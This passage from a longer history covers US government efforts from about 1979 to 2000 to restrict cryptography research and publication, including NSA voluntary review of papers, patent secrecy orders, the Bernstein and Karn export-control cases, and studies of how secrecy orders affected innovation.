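None of these accounts identifies a paper that went unpublished because of pressure on grants. The clearest harm was delay, as nearly four months passed between Barnes's call and Adleman's award. Adleman was also unusually well placed to refuse the NSA's offer, because he was already famous for RSA and the press took up his case within two weeks. A younger mathematician might have accepted the money or chosen another subject, and the newspapers would not have reported it.

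About two years after the new arrangements began, Landau found that cryptology proposals to the NSF had risen by 10 percent, the same growth as in other areas of theoretical computer science. She thought it was probably too soon to tell whether the NSA's restraints would discourage research. The increase is some evidence that researchers weren't leaving the field in large numbers, but it doesn't show whether applicants avoided particular questions or described their work more cautiously.

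The NSA did gain a lasting role in funding cryptography. Other NSF divisions informally began sending the agency proposals, so it could learn what academics planned to study before they had results. The agency's own program of unclassified grants made its first award in fiscal 1982 and had made four by the time Landau wrote. Martin Hellman, who had been one of the agency's most prominent critics, was among the first applicants.

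In July 1981 a group of the NSF's scientific advisers warned that the foundation's limited budget might soon let the NSA dominate the field of cryptography. In their view, cryptography stood out because a single agency had controlled it for nearly 30 years, not because it threatened national security more than many other areas of basic research. They recommended that the NSF encourage the Commerce Department to fund cryptography as well.

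## Voluntary review of cryptography papers after 1979

By March 1980 the NSA had almost stopped relying on secrecy orders. Inman told the House Committee on Government Operations that the agency had rescinded 62 orders in one recent year and had only seven left, six of which covered cryptologic inventions from the 1930s. The agency now needed the agreement of a board of its most senior employees before requesting another. Inman was more worried about academic papers, which patent law did not cover, and he wanted researchers to accept some limits on publishing them.

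### Inman's public case

The NSA had avoided publicity for 25 years. The government's official manual did not mention the agency until 1962, and no director testified to Congress in open session until 1975. In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. He wanted to discuss what lay "between the two extremes of 'that's classified' and 'that's academic freedom'". He indicated that the NSA would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets officials classify a private citizen's work.

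Inman gave a fuller argument in January 1979, in a speech to the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. He said the NSA's legal powers over private cryptography were "sparse", although critics had described the agency as a secret influence over the whole government. Neither export law nor secrecy orders covered a mathematician who simply mailed a paper to an American journal.

Inman repeated the NSA's fears that such papers would lead foreign governments to improve their ciphers and would expose the principles behind American ones. The second risk was serious because a single published advance could shorten the life of cipher machines that the government used for decades and could not quickly replace. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that some machines in use dated from shortly after the Second World War and that the NSA was designing equipment to last through 2030.

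In March 1980 Inman told Congress that outsiders had published no ideas that were new to the government. The committee pointed out that nobody could verify this claim. Inman also said his staff worried more about where "these same bright minds" might get to in ten years, which meant that the NSA wanted limits on publication mainly because of discoveries that outsiders had not yet made.

Martin Hellman thought the NSA had little left to protect. In a draft paper he gave the committee's staff, he argued that only third-world countries still lacked secure cipher equipment, and that they were catching up. He cited David Kahn's estimate that the NSA could read 4 percent of the traffic it intercepted, and thought the share was falling fast. He also argued that the United States, as the world's most computerized country, had the most to lose from weak commercial ciphers. This last argument is strong,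 but the 4 percent figure gives his case little support, because it was an outsider's guess and a small share of messages can contain most of the valuable intelligence.

### Why no law passed

In the *Science* interview, Inman hinted that the Carter administration might propose legislation within months. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had already recommended that the appropriate congressional committees clarify the government's role in public cryptology. The recommendation appeared in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, the summary of the inquiry that had looked into Meyer's letter.

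In his 1979 speech, Inman proposed conditions for any new restriction on publishing within the United States. He said it should cover only "a central core of critical cryptologic information" and that anyone who lost money because of it should receive full and prompt compensation. He also suggested that a special court with its own security precautions might review the government's decisions. These terms were more generous than those of the Invention Secrecy Act, under which no judge reviews an order before the Commissioner issues it.

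According to Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, the NSA later put a harsher proposal to academics. It offered two versions, one with review before publication and the other with criminal penalties afterwards. Both applied to information "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security", but the agency did not define the core of information it had in mind. Under either version, publishing an article on cryptography without first getting a license from the NSA would be a crime. The academics rejected the proposal, which mentioned judicial review only vaguely.

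Inman had by then lost some of his enthusiasm for a law. At the March 1980 hearing he spoke of finding the right kind of regulation, "not necessarily what kind of legislation". He conceded that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult and said no system would work unless the people it regulated had agreed to it. A licensing law would also have faced the First Amendment objections the Justice Department raised in 1978.

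The administration had no settled policy to put before Congress. The Commerce Department's telecommunications office was still comparing three approaches to private cryptography: severe restrictions, no change, and no restrictions. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, its contractors' analysis (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), was published in June 1981, after the academics had settled on a voluntary system.

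### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, had taken up Inman's request for talks. Participants at a meeting it convened in May 1979 recommended a joint study group, which the National Science Foundation agreed to fund. The Public Cryptography Study Group first met in Washington on March 31, 1980.

The group had nine members. The chairman was Werner Baum, who as chancellor in Milwaukee had protested against Davida's secrecy order. The cochairman was Ira Michael Heyman, a law professor about to become chancellor of the University of California at Berkeley. Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society, and Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel, represented the agency. Jonathan Knight came from the American Association of University Professors. The other four represented societies of engineers, computer scientists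 and mathematicians.

Cipher Deavours, a mathematics professor and an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, attended the second meeting as an observer. He wrote to Heyman that few of the members knew any cryptology, and compared the group to biologists assessing research in physics. Some members were or had been consultants for the NSA, so he did not consider them impartial.

The members also had no access to the evidence, because the group never sought security clearances. Schwartz therefore asked them to accept provisionally, on faith, that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. On May 29, 1980, the group voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint on publication, but postponed deciding whether such a system was desirable until it had worked out the details.

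The House committee disliked basing restrictions on "unnameable threats". To show why, it retold the press critic Ben Bagdikian's story about the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A courier brought Judge David Bazelon a message from the NSA's director, sealed inside three envelopes. It contained a decoded North Vietnamese naval order, and the government said that publishing it would cost American lives. George Wilson, a *Washington Post* reporter, then found the same text in a volume of Senate hearings that the government had printed in 1968. This mistake doesn't prove that the NSA was wrong about cryptography in 1980, but the study group could not have caught a similar one.

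The group first considered a compulsory system, in which researchers would have to submit every paper that met the NSA's definition of cryptography. It rejected this partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary arrangement.

In September 1980 a subcommittee under Heyman produced a plan it called "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Authors could choose whether to submit a paper, but if they and the NSA disagreed about it, an advisory committee would tell the agency's director whether the government should try to restrain publication. The full group met in California a week later and asked Heyman to revise the plan to make it voluntary. The version it adopted in 1981 left the final decision to the author.

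### How the review worked

A paper went through the following steps:

1. The NSA consulted the technical societies and decided which areas of research to cover.
2. It invited authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. It returned each manuscript promptly. If it wanted changes, deletions or a delay, it explained why "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five. The NSA's director appointed two members and the president's science adviser appointed three.
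5. The author and the journal then decided what to publish. Neither had to follow the advice, or to take part in the first place.

The appeal committee was less independent than its outside majority made it seem, because the science adviser also worked for the president. But the committee could only give advice, so its limited independence mattered less than it would have under a compulsory system.

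The group proposed the system as a trial. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as a two-year experiment that began in 1980. That start date is probably a year too early, because the group was still discussing a draft in October 1980. In April 1982 the NSA's new director sent the American Mathematical Society a letter outlining the procedures, and the society printed it for its members.

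The NSA had been discouraging publication informally for some time. In March 1980 Deavours told the House subcommittee that agency officials had led authors to withhold three articles during *Cryptologia*'s first three years. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew an accepted article on breaking the M-209, an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from NSA staff. Scientists at Sandia Labs withdrew an article on prime numbers after someone put pressure on their superiors.

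The third article was Deavours's own, a 100-page paper on how Polish codebreakers had solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had sent it to the NSA voluntarily and asked for an answer in about two weeks. Roughly three months later, somebody telephoned and asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to hold the paper back, but he told the subcommittee's staff that he "wanted a decent reason". The new system was at least meant to give authors like him a quick answer, some explanation and a second opinion.

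### Objections from Davida and the House committee

Davida was the only member who refused to endorse the plan. In a minority report, he argued against any restraint on private research in cryptography. He again objected that basic research was hard to separate from practical applications. He also feared that voluntary review would be a first step toward compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that the government needed to control the field.

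The second fear was reasonable. Pierce reported that the NSA responded to poor cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws, and he expected it to use the ITAR. If the agency could bring in legal penalties whenever too few people volunteered, the system was only partly voluntary. However, Congress never made the review compulsory.

The House committee published its reservations in December 1980, before the group had finished. It welcomed the talks, but said that an agreement allowing the government to interfere with basic research "would be no deal at all" unless it guaranteed First and Fifth Amendment rights. The Fifth Amendment protects due process and requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

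The committee's recommendations were practical:

- The Justice Department should determine whether the NSA had the authority to solicit papers for review, and whether doing so was compatible with the First Amendment.
- The NSA should give the study group the information it lacked and ask the American Council on Education to extend its life so that it could consider this material.
- The president should report to the committee before adopting any policy on public cryptography.
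- The NSA should give up its view that the less anyone published on cryptography, the better. Authors often sent it their manuscripts voluntarily, and the committee warned that it would exhaust their goodwill if it objected to everything without giving reasons.

The final plan partly met the constitutional objection, because a request that an author may ignore is not formally a prior restraint. But the plan offered no compensation to an author who agreed to a delay and therefore lost credit for a discovery.

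### What the review achieved

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedures. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases it reached a solution that satisfied everyone involved.

Pierce, by contrast, concluded that the system had failed, and quoted James Bamford's 1982 history of the NSA, which described researchers as having "all but officially ignored" the proposal. Judging by Wallerstein's figures, however, participation was incomplete but far from negligible. Wallerstein put the field at a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. If the review had been running for at most a year and a half, 46 papers would be about a third of everything published, and possibly more. Some probably came from MIT, which was already sending its cryptography papers to the agency.

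Wallerstein's figures suggest that the NSA found nearly all the papers it saw acceptable. They are weaker evidence about the papers it did not see, since an author who expected an objection had the most reason not to submit. The agency itself complained about unsubmitted papers because it feared missing a "blockbuster", a paper that reported a radical breakthrough. It thought this increasingly likely as companies drew more researchers into the field.

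The NSA also disliked that authors sent a manuscript to the agency and a journal at the same time, because the journal's referees could be reading it before the NSA had formed an opinion. The system was better suited to persuading a cooperative author to remove a paragraph than to containing a discovery like RSA, whose inventors had offered their report to anyone who sent them a stamped envelope.

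Earlier attempts at voluntary censorship in the United States had mixed results, as Pierce recounted. In the First World War, the government asked reporters to follow its rules on military information, but the same information appeared in publications that did not take part. A 1954 Commerce Department program to stop businessmen from sending unclassified strategic data abroad was largely ineffective. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code identifying the types of military information to withhold. The NSA was in a weaker position because the country was at peace and the agency could not publish a precise list of sensitive topics without helping the people it wanted to keep the information from.

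Even complete cooperation can do harm. In April 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves not to publish atomic research that might help Germany. Two years later a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that Fermi, Szilard and other leading physicists were no longer appearing in the journals. According to the historian David Holloway, whose work the House committee cited, Flyorov concluded that American nuclear research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet bomb. Review that affected two papers in 46 would not have left such a noticeable gap.

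Voluntary review worked fairly well for the researchers. They kept control over their papers, and in 1996 the National Research Council found that the NSA had requested only a few changes, with no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. The arrangement worked less well for the NSA, which could read many papers early and request occasional changes but couldn't guarantee that it would see a dangerous paper or stop its publication.

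The council described the procedure as still in effect in 1996, well after the trial should have ended. It did not say how many papers were submitted, so the review may have received few by then. Because participation was voluntary, the review could have fallen out of use without anyone formally ending it.

### Inman's warning and the National Academies

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, proposed a similar arrangement for other sciences. He told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a large scale. He suggested that scientists in fields including computing, lasers and crop projections consider possible harm to the nation when they reviewed each other's work, both before research began and before publication. He warned that Congress was likely to impose something stricter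 if scientists did not cooperate.

Officials were already using their existing powers more aggressively. According to Pierce, in August 1982 the Departments of State, Commerce and Defense forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an international optical engineering symposium in San Diego by threatening to enforce the ITAR.

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, had meanwhile set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Wallerstein wrote his account of the cryptography dispute for the panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*. He was cautious about extending the voluntary system to other sciences, where the government would find it much harder to tell whether a paper was dangerous. Cryptography was a tiny field in which most researchers knew each other and few papers caused trouble, and the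 NSA had the expertise to judge them because it used cryptography itself.

The panel published its report in September 1982. According to the National Research Council's summary, it concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security. The panel thought that most university research should be free of restrictions and that the government should classify the work that clearly needed protection. It accepted a small gray area between the two, in which the government might use contract terms to restrict foreign participation or to see a manuscript before publication, but it wanted strict limits on using such terms.

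### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan settled the question for federally funded research on September 21, 1985, by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

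Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires an agency to control the results of such research at a university or laboratory, the agency must classify them. It should decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards the grant or contract. The agency may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except as a statute provides.

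Reagan's rule was simpler than the Academy panel's because it left no general gray area in which an agency could decline to classify a project and still demand control over the resulting papers. An official who wanted secrecy had to say so openly and apply the formal standards for classification. Voluntary review of cryptography papers could continue because it restricted no one.

Because the directive made an exception for statutes, officials could still require an export license under the Arms Export Control Act or impose a secrecy order on a patent application under the Invention Secrecy Act. The directive also applied only to federally funded research.

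## Later orders, software exports and the courts, 1987–2000

Reagan's directive left the Invention Secrecy Act and the export laws in force, and officials soon applied both to cryptography that was already public. In January 1987 the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on an invention that its inventors had described in lectures on three continents. The order lasted about three months at most. In the 1990s the State Department required an export license for computer code on a disk, although it let anyone export the same code in a book. The government gave up most of its control over published code in 2000.

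### A secrecy order on Israeli research

Whoever checks a password also learns it, and can later pose as its owner. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, devised a scheme at the Weizmann Institute in Israel that avoids this problem. The owner of a secret number proves that she knows it without revealing anything about it, which computer scientists call a zero-knowledge proof. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (January 1988) explained both the mathematics and the dispute that followed.

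In a simplified version with small numbers, everyone divides each result by 77 and keeps only the remainder. The owner's secret is 10. Its square, 100, leaves 23, which she publishes. To prove that she knows the secret, she goes through these steps with the person checking her identity:

1. She picks a random number, say 20, squares it and sends the remainder, 15.
2. The checker tosses a coin. On heads he asks for the random number, and on tails he asks for the random number multiplied by the secret.
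3. On heads she sends 20, and he confirms that its square leaves 15. On tails she sends 46, the remainder of 20 × 10. He confirms that 46 squared leaves 37, the same remainder as 15 × 23.

An impostor can prepare a passing answer to whichever question she expects, but not to both, because anyone with both answers can divide one by the other to get the secret. She therefore passes a single round half the time and 20 rounds in a row about once in a million attempts. The checker sees either a random number or the secret disguised by one, and neither helps him impersonate the owner.

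With a number as small as 77, anyone could find the secret by trial and error. The real scheme uses the product of two primes of about 75 digits each, so finding the secret is as hard as factoring the product. The scheme also tests several secrets at once. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, Feige, Fiat and Shamir wrote that it was about 100 times as fast as RSA-based identification schemes, which made it practical for a chip in a plastic card.

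The three men applied for an American patent on July 9, 1986. Their application mentioned "potential military applications", so the Patent Office had to send it to all the defense agencies. The Army asked for a secrecy order, which the office issued on January 6, 1987, three days short of six months after they applied. The 1978 order on the Phasorphone had come after almost the same interval.

Like Davida, the inventors had to warn Americans who knew about the work and report any foreign nationals who did. Taken literally, the requirement covered their own colleagues in Israel, where they had done the research with Israeli money. Full compliance was impossible anyway, because they had lectured on the scheme in Israel, Europe and the United States during the summer of 1986, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley.

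They had also submitted a paper to a May 1987 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery in New York. Shamir wrote to the organizers that they had to destroy their copies and warn everyone who had handled the paper, and asked what he should do if the order was still in force in May.

The organizers told colleagues about the order, and scientists at Bell Labs made calls. A *New York Times* reporter prepared a front-page story. Several computer scientists and the reporter also called the NSA, which had not known about the order until after the Patent Office issued it. The government rescinded the order within two days. Shamir received official notice only a month and a half later, shortly before the conference. On May 26 he gave his talk to about 300 people and thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes.

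The NSA declined to comment, so Shamir's thanks are the best evidence that it intervened. The official reason for lifting the order was that the inventors were not Americans. Defense Department spokesmen said the Army's reviewers had not known the inventors' nationality or that the work was already public. Landau thought the government would probably have lifted the order even without the NSA's help.

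She suggested that the NSA stepped in to protect its relationship with researchers. By early 1988 they had voluntarily sent it more than 500 papers, and a secrecy order against one of the best-known people in the field might have made others less willing to send theirs. But she did not want the NSA to take over all patent reviews, because another time it might itself ask for secrecy. Under its present rules, the Patent Office does not send applications for inventions made abroad to the defense agencies, so the same mistake should be less likely now.

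### Ralph Merkle's cipher paper

In 1977 Ralph Merkle stood silently on a stage at Cornell while Martin Hellman presented his work. By 1989 Merkle was at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California, and had designed ciphers to run quickly on ordinary computers. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was better suited to special chips because each step looks up values in eight small tables. A chip can do these lookups all at once, but an ordinary processor must do them one after another. Merkle used a single larger table at each step and made each lookup depend on the one before, which scrambled the data more thoroughly for the same amount of work.

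Merkle estimated that DES ran five to ten times slower in software than an equally secure cipher designed for software. His own cipher could encrypt four to eight million bits a second on a workstation, and it allowed keys much longer than DES's 56 bits. With a cipher like this, people could encrypt their data without buying any equipment.

The NSA had reason to dislike the paper. Reporting for the *New York Times*, Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, noted that it discussed the design of the lookup tables, a subject on which the agency had restricted publication because of its connection with DES. But the people involved disagreed about who had stopped the paper:

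- Xerox executives said that the NSA had reviewed it and preferred that the company not publish it.
- An NSA spokeswoman said that the agency had no record of a review.
- Xerox's vice president for research called the delay a business decision that had nothing to do with pressure from the NSA.
- John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, said he had heard that the NSA threatened to stop buying from Xerox.

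Gilmore's account is secondhand. Xerox's two statements are hard to reconcile unless the company meant that it had received a request but made its own decision. Either way, a company that sells to the government has more to lose by refusing such a request than a professor does.

One of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to Gilmore. On July 13, 1989, Gilmore began selling copies for $10 each, which he announced on the Usenet computer network in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989). About 20 minutes later he posted the whole text, which went to more than 8,000 sites around the world. He argued that the paper counted as published because anyone could now buy it, so neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department could control its export.

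Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. According to Markoff, Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue him. Merkle's *Fast Software Encryption Functions* appeared in the proceedings of an August 1990 cryptography conference.

The NSA told Markoff that it approved about 93 percent of the papers it reviewed, a slightly lower share than in the early years, when it objected to two papers out of 35 (Landau's count) or 46 (Wallerstein's). Voluntary review required the cooperation of everyone who held a copy, and in Merkle's case one reviewer who disagreed defeated it.

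### Why a book could leave the country and a disk could not

By the 1990s many people wanted to distribute encryption as software, and the export rules treated software more strictly than text. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the munitions list. DES, the standard the government had adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. A company that wanted to avoid weapons licensing therefore had to sell foreign customers encryption much weaker than DES.

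In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code. The department ruled that the disk was a "defense article", the legal term for an item on the munitions list, and rejected two appeals.

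The ITAR treated printed code and cryptographic software differently. Printed code could qualify as technical data, which was exempt if anyone could buy or read it. But the munitions list named cryptographic software itself, and Karn sued the State Department after it maintained that the exemption did not cover items named on the list.

On March 22, 1996, Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. The Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing decisions to put items on the list, so only Karn's constitutional claims remained. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. He found that the government was trying to keep foreign targets from encrypting their messages, not to suppress an idea. He therefore applied a fairly lenient test from a 1968 case about burning draft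 cards. A restriction passes if the government has the power to impose it, it serves an important interest, and it limits speech no more than that interest requires.

Karn argued that the ciphers on the disk were already widely available abroad, or so weak that the NSA could break them. If he was right, the restriction achieved very little. Richey refused to consider the point because he regarded it as a foreign policy judgment for the president, so his ruling is not evidence that the control worked.

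Richey also thought it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, since Karn admitted that using the printed code, which had to be typed in or scanned, took more time and effort. The extra work might have put off a casual user but would hardly have troubled a foreign government. Karn appealed, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back after the export rules had changed.

### Bernstein's case and the move to the Commerce Department

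Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had more success with a similar challenge. His program, Snuffle, used a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a short output of fixed length from which nobody can recover the input. The ITAR controlled ciphers but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because it was easy to build a cipher around a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show how easy it was. The source code, which filled fewer than four printed pages, left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until the user added one.

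The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license to export the code, a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department dropped its claim over the paper. On April 15, 1996, about three weeks after Richey's decision, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a history of the case, describes this as the first such ruling. In December, Patel held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

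Shortly before that second decision, President Clinton had moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's ITAR to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR exempted software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already on sale abroad, but the new rules denied all these exemptions to encryption software. Putting an encryption program on a website also counted as an export unless the author took adequate precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed code remained exempt, although the Commerce Department reserved the right to restrict pages that a computer could easily scan. Bernstein still needed a license, now from Commerce instead of State.

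Patel ruled against the new regulations too, in August 1997, but her order did not take effect while the government appealed. On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

### Whether source code is speech

The government's main argument was that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine directly. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, translates it into the ones and zeros of object code. People write source code partly so that other people can read it, and cryptographers use it to state their methods precisely, as mathematicians use equations. She also thought the government's argument would reach too far, because computers would soon respond to spoken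 commands, and officials should not gain the power to license speech as a result.

Fletcher then found three faults in the licensing system:

- It applied directly to scientific expression.
- Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which left them almost unlimited discretion.
- It lacked safeguards against delay and error. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

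The last two faults are close to the ones that the Justice Department's lawyers had found in the ITAR in 1978.

Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. It did not cover all software, and she expressed no opinion on object code. The government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the court did not have to decide whether such a danger would justify a ban.

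Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, saw encryption source code mainly as a tool, because most people who obtain it want to protect their messages and have no interest in reading it. He pointed out that the rules let scholars print the code in articles, which suggested that the government was concerned with what the code did. But he accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, and thought Bernstein might win a narrower case about his own work. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, saw some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take up the case.

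Nelson relied on a decision against Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to publish his work on computers and the law. The government let him export his textbook without a license but not his encryption programs. In 1998 Judge Gwin, of the federal district court in northern Ohio, ruled for the government because he considered encryption source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and neighboring states, reversed the ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said that courts should consider what code can do when they judge a restriction. It sent the case back because the export rules had changed.

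The Junger ruling is therefore a firmer precedent than the better-known Bernstein opinion. A majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel, and the court's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the May opinion on September 30. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and on April 11, 2000, the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in July 2003 Patel held that he lacked standing to sue, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to a ruling. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still treats her 1997 decision as the leading case on encryption and free speech, but a district court's decision does not bind other judges.

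### Why the government loosened the rules

In January 2000, the Commerce Department issued rules that allowed anyone to post publicly available encryption source code on the internet without a license, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address. The rules also allowed companies to sell most finished products to private customers abroad after a one-time technical review, whatever the key length.

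The lawsuits cannot fully explain this change. No court order against the controls ever took effect, and the government had won against Karn and, initially, against Junger. But the coming rehearing gave the government a reason to act, because changing the rules first avoided the risk of a binding defeat. *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (FindLaw, 1999) predicted that the May ruling, if it survived, would force the administration and Congress to revisit their whole approach to encryption.

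But the government loosened its controls on both source code and finished products, which companies usually sell as object code. If the lawsuits had been the only problem, it could have freed source code alone, which suggests that commercial pressure mattered a great deal. The National Association of Manufacturers and a coalition of Silicon Valley software companies had filed briefs in Bernstein's case. Public complaints may have understated the industry's frustration. The National Research Council, in a passage that the Ninth Circuit quoted, reported that companies said they had a considerable incentive not to criticize the regulators, who had them at their mercy.

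Officials had earlier drafted rules, discussed in September 1995, that would have let a company export products with keys of up to 64 bits through the Commerce Department's easier process, according to the National Research Council. In return, a third party would have held copies of the keys so that the authorities could obtain them. Almost all the written comments on a similar plan for telephones, built around a device called the Clipper chip, had been hostile.

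Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case, since a customer who could not buy a good cipher from an American firm might buy one elsewhere. But Congress had recommended in 1969 that officials consider whether an item was available abroad, and in 1996 they still refused to exempt encryption software on that ground. Foreign competition alone therefore does not explain why they relaxed the controls in 2000.

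The internet made the controls much harder to enforce. The government could threaten the person who posted a program, and it opened a criminal investigation of one programmer, Philip Zimmermann, but it could not recall the copies already distributed. The internet also weakened the legal case for the controls. Foreigners can read almost any public website, so the export rules also restricted publishing to Americans. Commercial pressure and the internet probably did the most to convince officials that the controls were no longer worth keeping. The Bernstein case probably helps explain why published source code received such generous terms.

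### What the government still controls

The 1996 transfer covered only nonmilitary encryption and left ciphers designed for military use under the ITAR. Commercial encryption products are still subject to the EAR, and some exports require a license or a government review. Published encryption source code is nearly free of controls, and since 2021 it has required notice to the government only if it uses nonstandard cryptography.

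None of the three lawsuits concerned the Invention Secrecy Act. A cryptographer can now post a new cipher online without a license, but if she applies for a patent before publishing the cipher, a defense agency can still have the application placed under a secrecy order.

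## What secrecy orders did to inventors and to innovation

Reporters or colleagues took up the cases of the inventors who received the cryptography orders of 1978 and 1987, and those orders ended within six months. Many other orders last for years and attract no attention. Economists have found that secrecy orders appear to have reduced later invention, both in the Second World War and between 1982 and 2000. Inventors have a legal right to compensation for their losses, but the government has rarely compensated private inventors.

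### The wartime orders

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2023) studies the wartime program because the government imposed secrecy on a large scale and then lifted most of it on a single day. According to Gross's April 2022 manuscript, the Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications filed. Cryptography was among the most affected fields. About 45 percent of the cryptography applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents had been under an order. Two wartime cryptography applications did not become patents until 2000.

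Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives. The archives also listed about 19,000 applications that officials had reviewed but not restricted, which gave him a comparison group. He left out the patents from the atomic bomb project because the government did not release them with the others in 1945.

He studied firms that had patents before 1940 and received at least one wartime secrecy order. For each field a firm worked in, he calculated the share of its wartime applications that had been made secret, then checked whether the firm still patented in that field after the war. The firms with the highest shares were the most likely to have stopped. His estimates imply that a firm with all its applications in a field under secrecy was about 30 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1951–1955 than a firm with almost none, after accounting for their patenting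 in the early 1930s. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

Small firms suffered most, with a gap of about 65 points in the early 1950s for those with fewer than 20 patents before the war. Gross found no significant drop among firms that held contracts with the government's wartime research office, a customer that was allowed to see their inventions.

Patent records cannot show whether firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. Gross thinks firms changed their research. If they had only switched from patents to trade secrets, he would expect large firms to have reacted more strongly than small ones, but small firms reacted more.

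The orders also seem to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the chemical manufacturer with the most secrecy orders, for 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About one in ten terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. National Cash Register risked losing its British patent rights because its American secrecy order prohibited it from pursuing an application in Britain.

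Gross measured the effect on other inventors by counting citations. A patent cites earlier patents on closely related inventions, so the number of citations it later receives roughly measures how much work followed from it. Directly comparing secret and public patents would be misleading because officials tended to restrict the more important inventions. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

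Gross therefore compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. Most of the remaining orders ended in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from early 1945 only for months. Among owners without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive any citation than those filed in 1940, after he adjusted for the pattern among public patents. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then faded. A round of improvements to the secret inventions seems never to have been made, although other inventors did not overlook those inventions permanently.

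The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so the count misses the earliest follow-on work. Gross got similar results when he traced new words from patent titles through later patents. He could not establish that secrecy reduced American invention as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war, and nobody knows how fast they would have grown without secrecy.

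### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Applying Gross's results to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is risky because the war was an unusual time for research. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders issued under the act itself to test whether patents spread knowledge, as the patent system assumes. Secrecy orders allow such a test because they stop the inventor from publishing the invention in any form.

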